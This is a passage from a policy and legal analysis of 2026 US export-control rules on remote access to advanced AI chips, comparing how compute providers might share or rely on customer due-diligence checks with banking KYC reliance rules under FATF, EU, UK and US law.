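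The bureau's introduction to the rule calls for "rigorous" KYC by the operator, but the certification that the exporter must make about the operator's procedures does not use that word. It requires the exporter only to obtain a description of the procedures and submit it. The bureau can refuse the licence if the procedures described are weak, so in effect the bureau, not the exporter, judges the quality of the operator's checks.

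The exporter may obtain the list of remote users from the operator, or from anyone else in the transaction who knows who they are. It may also carry out the verification for IaaS "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". This comes closer to reliance than anything in the 2024 reseller duty, because the exporter uses information from a foreign firm to meet its own obligation. But it lacks most of the conditions that banks must meet to rely on another firm's checks. The exporter does not have to obtain identity documents or secure access to them, and nobody has to supervise the Shanghai operator's customer checks. A bank that relied on the Dublin accountant's checks on those terms would breach Recommendation 17.

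In its paperwork estimate, the bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work on them in total, or about 17 minutes each. Such estimates follow a formula and shouldn't be taken too literally, but 17 minutes is too little time to investigate the contents of a document from Shanghai rather than just attach it.

The same rule is much stricter about the hardware. An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The rule does not require an outside audit of the operator's KYC. One reason may be that a laboratory can test chips before they are exported, whereas the operator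 will keep signing up customers abroad for years afterward. The bureau does say that it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

### Remote access, November 2026

The January rule covered remote users only where chips went to China or Macau. A Chinese company could also rent chips in Malaysia, and for years the US government accepted that this was outside its export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The opinion concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad, and a customer who only logs in receives none of these.

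Commerce then tightened the rules on hardware. It issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to China-headquartered companies even outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

Megaspeed shows why the government wanted more. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes it as a Singapore-based firm that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Such diversion would have broken US law, but on the bureau's old view the rentals did not need a licence.

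The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding immediately, while the agency takes comments and may revise it. The rule adds section 744.24, aimed at rentals, and a separate licence requirement for five countries, aimed at diversion. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the official term.

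#### The threshold

Section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

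"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. About 760 H200s together reach the threshold, which is less than 4 percent of the chips in a data centre with 20,000 H200s.

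TPP measures capacity at a given moment, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses that capacity. A Chinese company with 700 H200s could train for a year and stay below the 12,000,000 threshold. Egan and Heim's threshold was instead the amount of computation used to train a model, which a customer with few chips could eventually reach.

Operators can't stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between sites that work as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator that serves a Chinese company with 400 H200s in Jakarta and 400 more at a linked site in São Paulo is therefore over the threshold. But the company could rent 400 from each of two unconnected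 operators without putting either over it, and the operators might not know about each other. This is the structuring problem again, and no single provider's customer check would reveal it.

Whether customers are counted together or separately matters just as much. Ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H200s each would exceed the threshold if counted together, but each would fall far short of it alone. The bureau's summary of the rule refers to "companies", while its description of section 744.24 refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating computing power for customers from the listed countries from the rest, and to comment on both the threshold and how to add up computing power across customers.

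#### Knowledge and ownership

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter that sells chips to an operator in Johor, Malaysia, therefore can't protect itself by not asking about the operator's customers. It is in a much better position if it asks, gets a plausible answer and has no reason to doubt it, even if the answer was false. By contrast, a bank that relied on a false file would still have failed in its customer due diligence.

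The rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The Johor operator would trace a customer's owners much as a bank does, but a bank is looking for a natural person, while the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a Singapore company with no parent company, it may have its headquarters in Singapore and fall outside the requirement. The operator's due diligence should still reveal the owner, and the operator would then have to ask whether the company really runs its business from Singapore.

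The exporter in California and the operator in Johor may both have to investigate the same chain of ownership, and the exporter can hardly do it without the operator's help. A reliance rule would be useful here. The closest equivalent in US export law is the bureau's long-standing guidance that exporters may accept a customer's representations if there are no "red flags" and no express requirement to look further. The operator could make such a representation by certifying that none of its large customers has a Chinese parent. But a demand for robust due diligence looks very much like a requirement to look further, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on the certificate alone. The exporter could give the certificate little weight if the operator turned out to offer Chinese-language support and bill half its customers in Shenzhen.

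According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original deal. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control. Export rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but section 744.24 makes no such exception. The Johor operator needs a US licence before it takes on a large Chinese customer, even if it has never dealt with an American company.

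This removes one way to avoid the 2024 proposal. A Chinese customer gains nothing by leaving an American cloud company for a Malaysian one if both use chips that US law covers. The customer would have to find other chips, and Egan and Heim feared that this would help China build its own supply.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Comments close on 19 January, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether the bureau will change the threshold.

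#### Five countries and a warning

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

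An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian rival needs one and cannot earn the exemption by checking its customers more thoroughly. The distinction has some basis, because it is easy to verify where a company is headquartered and the US government has more power over an American parent. A separate American programme, for "validated end users", does approve particular foreign recipients in advance. The headquarters exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if the American company's data centre in Johor serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

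The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the possible consequences: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the country in the export-control system, and bans on dealing with the foreign persons involved. These measures are a more graduated version of the threat Egan and Heim had imagined, in which the United States would withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate. Unlike a FATF listing, they do not depend on private firms becoming alarmed, and other governments do not review them.

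Deciding what counts as tolerance could be awkward. Tang reports that Malaysia was investigating whether companies' re-exports of chips complied with Malaysian law. A re-export could therefore be legal in Malaysia but still be what the US government considers evasion.

The rule also applies to chip factories. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer without "approved" or "authorized" status, US rules presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The November rule gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. The designer's official status partly replaces a customer check. The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and which the government never enforced.

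### How people received the November rule

Members of Congress had wanted something like section 744.24 for some time. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. According to Tang, many lawmakers and policymakers think the controls are too weak. Senators have proposed other bills, including one that would have Commerce track chips to make sure they stay where they are supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) by arguing that controls on remote access should match those on physical shipment.

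That argument is good as far as it goes, since a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on purchased chips. But customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, while only the data centre, or somebody with access to its records, can see who has logged in. The rule therefore depends much more on foreign operators' customer checks than a ban on shipments does.

Lawyers have objected to the bureau's view of past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies significant but contestable. Wiley states that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would require a licence. It thinks the rule narrows the bureau's old position without entirely overturning it. The dispute matters to an operator that signed a Chinese customer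 in 2025 after reading the 2009 opinion. If the bureau is right, the operator's customer check may have been inadequate even then, although no rule specified what to look for.

The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury is the parent department of FinCEN, so it has far more experience of customer checks than most of the government. But Commerce has to issue the licences and judge whether a data centre operator in Johor has been diligent.

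Treasury and Commerce were already at odds over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. In June 2025, they said, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. By that account, Nvidia stopped about a month after the request for its records and well over a year before section 744.24 existed.

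## Which checks can be shared, and how the records pass

Under the November rule, a data centre has to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer uses. Another provider that has already checked the customer can pass on the headquarters location but not the customer's total use, because it only sees use of the chips it rents out itself. Banks have the same difficulty with a customer who holds accounts at several banks, and banking law leaves each bank to monitor the accounts it holds.

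### Why each bank does its own monitoring

The parts of CDD that are open to reliance (identity, beneficial owner and purpose) describe a customer at the start of a relationship. Monitoring compares the customer's later activity with what the bank expected. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) explains that a bank can recognise an unusual transaction only if it understands the customer's normal activity. The accountant in Dublin can tell the Luxembourg bank that the client owns two companies and lives on their dividends, but has no access to her new account and won't see if she starts wiring money to Panama every Friday.

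Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a bank that relies on another firm must still work out what activity to expect, whether the customer is high-risk and whether a transaction is suspicious. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Use of reliance to carry out AML due diligence* similarly advises its members to assess the risk and keep monitoring, even if somebody else has made the checks.

The European Union's new regulation divides CDD into nine measures instead of FATF's four parts, and allows reliance for only three of them. Besides monitoring, the relying firm must itself:

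- screen the customer against sanctions lists;
- find out what the customer's business is;
- look for politically exposed persons, meaning senior officials, their families and close associates;
- identify anyone else for whose benefit the customer acts;
- confirm that whoever signs for the customer has the authority to do so.

Some of these facts would be easy to pass on. A board resolution that lets the finance director sign is equally good evidence in Luxembourg and Dublin. British rules do extend reliance to checks on the people who act for a customer, according to *Reliance arrangements*, a page in the British tax authority's handbook for its anti-money-laundering inspectors. The rules exclude the enhanced checks that high-risk customers require. So the boundary between checks that can be shared and those that can't is partly a choice about how much a firm should do for itself.

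Banks can also share monitoring records. If two members of a banking group have the same customer, Article 26 of the EU regulation requires each to take account of the customer's dealings with the other. It imposes no such duty on unrelated banks, and two competing compute providers resemble unrelated banks.

### The five-day procedure

Suppose EU law made compute providers obliged entities, and the drug-design company from Singapore applied to the German provider for chips. The Japanese provider already has a file on the company. Once the two providers had signed the written agreement that Article 49 requires, the German provider would obtain the details of identity, owners and purpose from that file. It would also make sure it could get copies of the information the Japanese provider collected to identify the company, the documents or other trustworthy sources used to verify the company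 and its owners, and whatever was recorded about purpose. The Japanese provider would have to supply all this without delay, and within five working days. If both providers belonged to one group, an internal procedure could replace the agreement.

A firm must normally verify a customer's identity before the relationship begins, so the company might wait a week for its account. A contract for hundreds of chips takes longer than that to negotiate, so the delay hardly matters. But for customers who expect to open a small account in ten minutes, providers would have to automate the exchange or do without it.

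The British handbook sets no number of days and tells inspectors to take a common-sense approach. In one of its case studies, an estate agent selling a property for a company makes no checks because the company's conveyancer mentions having checked its beneficial owners. The handbook concludes that the agent failed to carry out CDD, and that this was not reliance because the conveyancer had never agreed to hand over the results. Likewise, a German provider would not be relying on a Japanese provider's checks if it had only heard from a salesperson there that a customer was "fully vetted".

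A firm that leaves the documents with the other firm could lose access to them. The Basel Committee expects banks to keep CDD records for at least five years after a relationship ends. If the company left a Japanese bank in 2027, the bank could destroy the file in 2032, even if a German bank still relied on it. A compute provider might delete its file much sooner, unless a law or the agreement prevented it, and a small provider might go bankrupt. The German provider would be wise to take copies at the start.

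### When the facts change

In March, the file shows that two founders own the company. In June, they sell it to a group based in Shanghai. The German provider's copy is still accurate for March, but it is now wrong about who owns the company, which is the fact that matters most to the US government.

Article 26 requires a firm to update its information at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest, or sooner if the customer's circumstances change or the firm learns of a relevant fact. In a reliance arrangement this duty falls on the German provider, since updating is part of monitoring. Article 49 does not require the Japanese provider to tell the German provider when its file changes, so the two firms would have to write that into their agreement. Even then, the Japanese provider might learn of the sale late, because it would have stopped monitoring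 the company if the company had moved all its work to Germany.

Five years is too long for compute, because under the November rule a change of parent could mean that an operator needs a licence on the day the sale closes. The German provider should therefore also make the company itself promise, in the rental contract, to report any change of control within days. A dishonest company would break that promise, but the breach would give the provider grounds to cut it off. The age of the evidence also matters. AMLA's consultation draft of February 2026 noted that a recent document may be more reliable than one several years old, unless a public authority issued it.

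Facts that can change overnight can be handled the way sanctions are. EU banks have to check their customers again whenever the authorities add a name to a sanctions list. The lists are public, so a compute provider could easily do the same, and it would gain nothing by using another firm's result from last month.

An accurate identity file may also omit why a customer is looking for a new supplier. The Basel Committee warns banks that a new customer's previous bank may have asked for the old account to be closed because it suspected a crime. Likewise, the Japanese provider might have expelled the company for letting strangers use the provider's chips, and the company's certificate of incorporation would not show this. The German provider should ask about it separately.

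These problems grow if the German provider passes its copy to a third firm. The Basel Committee tells banks to identify and reduce the extra risk in chains of reliance, and notes that some countries prohibit such chains. A provider in Brazil that received the March file from Germany would have no agreement with the only firm that had seen the original documents.

### What one compute provider can tell another

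The facts that governments want about a compute customer differ in where the evidence lies and how long it stays true.

| Fact | Where the evidence is | Can another provider supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company register, certificate of incorporation | Yes, and it seldom changes |
| Beneficial owner | Share registers, ownership chart, passports | Yes, until shares change hands |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Ownership chart, group accounts, signs of where managers work | Yes, if it traced companies as well as people |
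| Intended use | The customer's own statement | In part, since the customer may want something different from each provider |
| Amount of computing power | Each provider's billing and allocation records | Only for its own chips |
| Actual workload | The customer's programs and data, patterns of use on the machines | Only what it could see on its own machines |

A file made for banking purposes could omit the parent's headquarters. Under EU law, a person's shares generally make them a beneficial owner only if they hold at least 25 percent, directly or through other companies. An investor in Shanghai who owns half of a holding company that owns 45 percent of the drug company has 22.5 percent and falls below that threshold. If a bank can find no beneficial owner, as may happen when thousands of small shareholders own the parent, it records the names of the company's senior managers instead.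 The German provider could not tell from those names whether the parent is in Shanghai. It should ask for the whole ownership chart, which a careful bank will already have because it has to understand the customer's structure.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for a single company, could help here because its public record can name the company's ultimate parent. The Basel Committee suggests that banks use LEIs to trace the group structures of other banks, provided that the companies concerned have codes and report their parents, which not every company does.

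Intended use is the least reliable of the facts that banking law allows firms to share. The company told the Japanese provider why it wanted Japanese chips, but it may want German chips for another project. Under Article 25 of the EU regulation, a bank's questions about purpose can include the estimated amount of activity. If the Japanese file includes the company's estimate that it would need 600 chips to simulate proteins, the German provider can compare the new order with that estimate. It should still ask the company again what the chips are for, which takes almost no effort.

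The German provider's billing records cover only the chips it rents out. If the company rents through the Japanese provider, as in case two, the German provider would need regular reports on how the Japanese provider splits its total between customers, because a file from March would not include June's usage.

A provider can learn something about the actual workload from how customers log in. In its guidance, the Central Bank of the UAE tells financial firms that use digital identity systems to consider login data, such as location and internet address, when they judge whether a customer's activity is normal. The German provider could notice that a company with all its staff in Singapore logs in from Shenzhen every morning. Software that disguises a user's location would hide this, but careless customers might not use it. The Japanese provider's file could not include these logins because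 they took place on the German provider's machines.

### Two accurate files and 19 million TPP

Suppose that the Shanghai group now owns the company, which rents 600 Nvidia H100 chips from each provider. US export rules define a chip's TPP as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include this doubling. The main server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so both give the same result. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but that figure doesn't count under the rules.

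- One H100: 989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP
- One provider: 600 × 15,800 = about 9.5 million TPP
- Both providers: 1,200 × 15,800 = about 19 million TPP

The Japanese provider discovers the sale and sends the German provider a new file that names the Shanghai parent. Both providers now know who their customer is. Each supplies less than the 12 million TPP at which the November rule requires a licence, and their data centres are not linked, so neither has to apply, even though the company has 19 million TPP in all. Neither provider has made a mistake, and a more thorough identity check would not have changed the outcome.

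The German provider does learn from the transfer that the company has had an account in Japan. It could ask how many chips the company rents there. But the company may lie, and the Japanese provider may refuse to discuss a current customer's orders. If the company had gone to a third provider that made its own check, the German provider would not have learned even that much.

Someone has to add up the amounts. In a 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan suggested that cloud companies report every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. These reports could reveal a surge in demand from China, but the 1,200 chips would be hidden in a regional total, possibly Singapore's. Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share information about individual customers approaching the threshold.

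The result then depends on what counts as approaching the threshold. Their earlier paper suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold for computation. With a threshold of 12 million TPP, an 80 percent line would be 9.6 million, and the amount rented from each of the two providers would fall just short of it. A 50 percent line would be 6 million, so both would report the company and an authority could add the figures. The company could respond by renting 300 chips from each of four providers, or about 4.7 million TPP each, and none of them would report it. A lower line would catch that too, but providers would also report many more ordinary customers.

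Each report would need at least an identifier for the customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the dates. The dates matter because, if the company gave up the Japanese chips in June and took the German ones in July, it would never have more than 9.5 million TPP at once. A government that cares about training runs would also need to know how many hours the chips ran. The 2023 order, since revoked, initially set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All 1,200 chips, working on 16-bit numbers at their full theoretical speed, would take more than two and a half years to reach that threshold.

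The shared file is still useful for this. If the company had opened its German account through a sister company with another name, the authority would need to know that both companies had the same parent before it could add the two reports together. But the two providers would probably report to different governments, so Germany and Japan would have to exchange the reports.

### What stops competitors from passing records

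#### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, so it protects the founders' passports and home addresses but generally not the company's registration number. To send personal data outside the European Economic Area, a firm usually needs either an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or a contract with approved safeguards. The EU and Japan recognised each other's protection in 2019, so the two providers can pass a file between them fairly easily. Sending one to a country without such a decision takes more legal work.

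The German provider also needs a lawful reason to process the data. A bank can cite its duties under anti-money-laundering law, but a compute provider could not cite a US export rule, because under the GDPR a legal obligation has to come from EU law or the national law of a member state. The provider would probably have to obtain consent, or show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The founders will readily consent if it saves them paperwork, but consent may be harder to get from a minority shareholder whose passport is also in the file and who may never have heard of the provider.

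According to the Basel Committee, some countries still restrict banks from sending customers' names and balances across borders, sometimes even between a branch and its head office. The committee sees no justification for laws that block such transfers within a bank. Two unrelated cloud companies, with no banking regulator to argue their case, can expect more trouble sharing records than a single bank can have moving its own.

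#### Trade secrets and motives

A customer's order can reveal its plans. A rival drug company would like to know that the Singapore company has just doubled its chips, and a rival provider would be interested in what it pays for them. Confidentiality clauses can protect much of this information, and an identity file doesn't have to include orders or prices.

Giving the first provider a reason to share its records may be the harder problem. The Dublin accountant loses nothing when a client opens a bank account in Luxembourg, but the Japanese provider may lose revenue if the company can move to Germany without repeating its paperwork. Reliance doesn't oblige the provider to help, so it might want a fee or the same service in return. A legislature could instead give customers the right to have their file sent to the new provider. This would be a modest extension of EU law, which already requires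 cloud companies to help customers move their data to another provider.

#### Competition law

Both EU and US law restrict exchanges of information between competitors that could help them coordinate prices or divide up customers. Sharing a certificate of incorporation is harmless, but a regular list of named customers and the number of chips each one rents is the kind of information that worries competition authorities. The number of chips each customer rents is what providers most need to know to find the 19 million TPP, and it is also the riskiest information for them to exchange.

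Heim and Egan suggested sending the information one way, from companies to the government. They also proposed private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which firms can find the names that appear on all their lists without showing one another the rest. Each provider would enter its near-threshold customers and learn only which of them also buy heavily elsewhere. The German provider would still learn that a large customer has another supplier, which its sales staff could use. One-way reporting avoids this problem, but it requires customers to trust the government with the data, and foreign customers of an American provider may not.

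### Central KYC registers

Firms can put customer files in a shared database, often called a KYC utility, instead of passing them to one another. The customer supplies its documents once, the operator checks them, and every participating firm can look them up. The Basel Committee sees possible savings for correspondent banks and says that supervisors should not, in principle, object to these utilities if the correspondent bank keeps final responsibility for CDD.

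Swift, the cooperative that runs the main messaging network for international payments, has operated a shared registry of customer checks for correspondent banking since 2014. A bank fills in a standard set of information about itself, Swift reviews it, and the bank decides which other banks may see it. Thousands of banks take part. Six large Nordic banks, including Nordea and Danske Bank, founded a joint venture for checks on corporate customers in 2019, later named it Invidem, and closed it within five years. Banks in Singapore dropped a similar plan in 2018 because it would have cost more than they expected.

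One likely reason for the difference is that some customers have to answer the same questions more often than others. A bank in Ghana may answer them for a dozen correspondent banks, so it gains a lot from answering them once. A furniture company in Oslo has one or two banks and gains little, while its banks have to agree on a common standard and pay for the system. By the same reasoning, a compute register would suit foreign resellers and the few developers that rent thousands of chips from several providers, but it would be a poor investment for the many customers with a single small account.

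The EU's central registers of beneficial owners suggest how to keep such a database accurate. Banks must consult the registers and also verify the owners by other means. A bank that finds a discrepancy between a register and its own information generally has to report it within 14 calendar days. Under a similar rule for a compute register, the German provider would report the Shanghai sale it discovered, and the entry would be corrected for everyone. A neutral operator could also collect each provider's TPP figures and add them up without showing them to competitors, but this would go well beyond KYC.

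### Digital credentials that a customer carries

With a reusable credential, the customer keeps the file. An issuer checks the company and gives it a digitally signed statement, for instance that it is registered in Singapore and that its ultimate parent is also there. The company shows this statement to the German provider, which checks the signature and whether the issuer has cancelled the statement. A well-designed credential can prove where the parent is without revealing the shareholders' home addresses. The issuer doesn't need to know where the company uses the credential, so competitors don't have to deal with one another.

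The European Union's regulation accepts electronic identification in place of a passport if it meets one of EU law's two higher assurance levels, "substantial" or "high". As with the identity vendors, the bank is usually using it as evidence in its own check, which is not reliance. The British handbook treats an art dealer's use of an online platform to screen customers the same way, even if the dealer says it "relies" on the platform.

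Reliance applies when the issuer is itself a regulated firm. Finextra's *FATF zeroes in on digital ID as key to AML compliance* reports that FATF's 2019 draft guidance applied Recommendation 17 to regulated firms that provide digital identity systems to other regulated firms. The Singapore company's bank could also be a good issuer for compute, since it has already traced the owners and has a supervisor. It would have to start recording where the ultimate parent is headquartered, and to cancel the credential promptly when the founders sell.

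## Who is liable when the borrowed check is wrong

If the Singapore company's bank misread the ownership chart, the German provider would receive a validly signed credential that misstates the parent's location. The case for copying the banking rule relies on the German provider having enough to lose from such a mistake to examine a borrowed check carefully before accepting it. How much it stands to lose depends on who is liable for the mistake, how large the penalty is and how often regulators impose it.

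### Responsibility stays with the relying firm

FATF and the EU both leave "ultimate responsibility" with the relying firm, in almost the same words. The FATF rule is Recommendation 17, as CFATF reproduces it, and the EU rule is Article 48 of its regulation, in *General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (European Union, 2024). Neither makes an exception for a firm that chose its partner carefully.

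In Britain, regulation 39 of the Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017 lets a firm rely on another firm's customer checks, but the relying firm "remains liable for any failure to apply such measures". It must arrange to get copies of the customer's identification records immediately on request, and must require the other firm to keep them for the statutory period. A foreign firm qualifies if it is subject to equivalent rules and supervision. Before 30 June 2026, British firms could not rely on firms in any "high-risk third country". The ban now covers only countries on FATF's black list, so British firms have more foreign firms to choose from.

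An earlier British rule, which Better Regulation reproduces, also let a bank rely on a firm that it had reasonable grounds to believe was qualified. The current regulation has dropped that allowance, so a British bank that honestly mistakes an unsupervised accountant for a supervised one can no longer validly rely on the accountant's check. Under both versions, the bank is liable if the check was poor.

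A bank that relies on another firm's check is liable if that firm was careless, but not for every criminal who gets through. Suppose the accountant in Dublin examined the client's passport properly, but it was a forgery good enough to fool a border guard. The bank would probably have complied with the law if its own staff had done the same check, so it has probably complied by relying on the accountant. But if the accountant only glanced at a photocopy, the bank has failed in its duty, even though it couldn't see how the accountant worked.

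Under Regulation 39, a firm must also remain liable for the failures of its agents and contractors. *Reliance arrangements*, from the handbook used by the British tax authority's inspectors, applies this rule to an art dealer, which is liable for any failings in the checks it ran through an online platform. A British firm therefore can't reduce its liability by calling a contractor a relied-upon firm, or the other way round.

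### The American safe harbour

American banks can escape liability for another firm's mistake. In 2003 the Treasury and the banking regulators were writing the rule that requires banks to have customer identification programs. Many commenters wanted to avoid repeating checks that another firm, often in the same group, had already made. The final rule allows reliance on three conditions, which now stand in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*:

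- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution has to have an anti-money-laundering program, and a "Federal functional regulator" regulates it.
- The other institution signs a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has implemented its program and will carry out the specified parts of the bank's identification program.

The two institutions must also share the customer. The regulation does not cover mistakes by the other institution, but the agencies addressed them in their explanation of the rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003). A bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it has the contract and the certifications. If any condition is missing, the bank is solely responsible. Lawyers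 call this a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions.

The protection does not cover checks done by agents. A bank may let a car dealer check the identity of someone borrowing to buy a car, but the bank is responsible for the dealer's work. FinCEN's *Guidance on Customer Identification Regulations Financial Crimes Enforcement Network FAQs* likewise requires a bank that accepts a digital certificate as evidence of identity to make sure that the issuer is as strict as the bank would be. American banks therefore have a reason, which British banks lack, to prefer reliance to outsourcing.

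The same guidance gives some idea of what "reasonable" means. A bank that wants to rely on an identity check another institution made before the rule existed could justify this by reviewing the procedures that institution used at the time and finding them adequate. Those procedures do not have to be identical to the bank's own.

#### Can a foreign firm qualify?

The Federal functional regulators are the federal banking and credit-union agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. None of them regulates an accountant in Dublin or a bank in Tokyo, so an American bank cannot use the safe harbour when it relies on either. The Tokyo bank's New York branch could qualify if it had its own relationship with the customer, because the rule treats US branches of foreign banks as banks. An American bank's London subsidiary would probably not qualify,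 since the identification rule does not apply to any part of a bank outside the United States.

Even some American firms fall outside it. In June 2026 FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed similar rules for issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would let a state-regulated issuer rely on a bank's subsidiary, but would not let the subsidiary rely on that issuer. The agencies acknowledge the disparity and ask for comments on all aspects of the proposal.

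The stablecoin proposal also raises a doubt about the safe harbour. Its conditions are nearly identical to those for banks, and the agencies describe it as consistent with the bank rule. But they add that an issuer "would remain responsible for its compliance", and the published discussion of reliance does not repeat the 2003 promise. This could mean that an issuer complies by meeting the conditions, as a bank does, or that the agencies now want the relying firm to be responsible for everything. The bank regulation has never contained the promise, so a cautious bank should not treat it as certain.

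American and European rules assign liability differently. An American regulator can excuse a bank that relied on another institution's check because that institution is also under federal supervision, and the regulators expect to share information about both. If the other institution were in Tokyo, excusing the bank could leave no one for an American regulator to punish. The EU and Britain accept foreign checks, but they always have a domestic firm to hold responsible. A compute rule that both excused the relying provider and accepted foreign checks would have neither domestic supervision of the firm that did the check nor a domestic firm to hold responsible for it.

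### Fines, indemnities and crimes

Suppose that EU law made compute providers obliged entities, and a German supervisor fined a German provider €1 million for relying on a faulty customer file from a Japanese provider. An agreement between the two providers about who bears the loss would not change the fine. But their contract might contain an indemnity, a promise by the Japanese provider to compensate the German one.

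An indemnity gives the firm that sees the documents a reason to be careful. But the Japanese provider would risk €1 million to save a competitor the price of a routine check, so it would probably refuse, charge a fee or insist on a low cap. It might also be bankrupt by the time the fine arrived, and courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a promise to pay another firm's regulatory penalty. If the indemnity covered everything, the German provider would have less reason to look at the file.

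The Japanese provider could also face a penalty from its own regulator, if it had one, just as the Dublin accountant could under Irish law, so one careless check could lead to two penalties.

Criminal liability usually requires much more than a faulty customer file. In the United States, criminal penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act apply to wilful violations, according to the Federal Register notice on stablecoins. A bank that honestly accepted a poor check would not have committed a crime, but a manager who knew that the other firm had invented the file might have. In Britain, a breach of the regulations can be an offence, but someone who took all reasonable steps to avoid it has a defence. Criminal law therefore gives an honest but lazy firm little extra reason to be careful.

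EU supervisors can fine a firm for mere negligence. Article 55 of a directive that the European Union (2024) adopted alongside its regulation requires each member state to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 10 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banks and other financial institutions. For other obliged entities, the maximum must be at least €1 million or twice the benefit from the breach. The actual fine may be far smaller, because supervisors must consider the firm's degree of responsibility, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the firm gained. A bank that chose a good partner but was unlucky should therefore pay less than one that never looked at the customer's file.

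### When reliance pays

A firm that cares only about money will rely on a borrowed check when

S > Δp × F

S is the cost the firm saves by not making its own check. Δp is the probability of a penalised error with the borrowed check minus the probability with the firm's own. F is the penalty.

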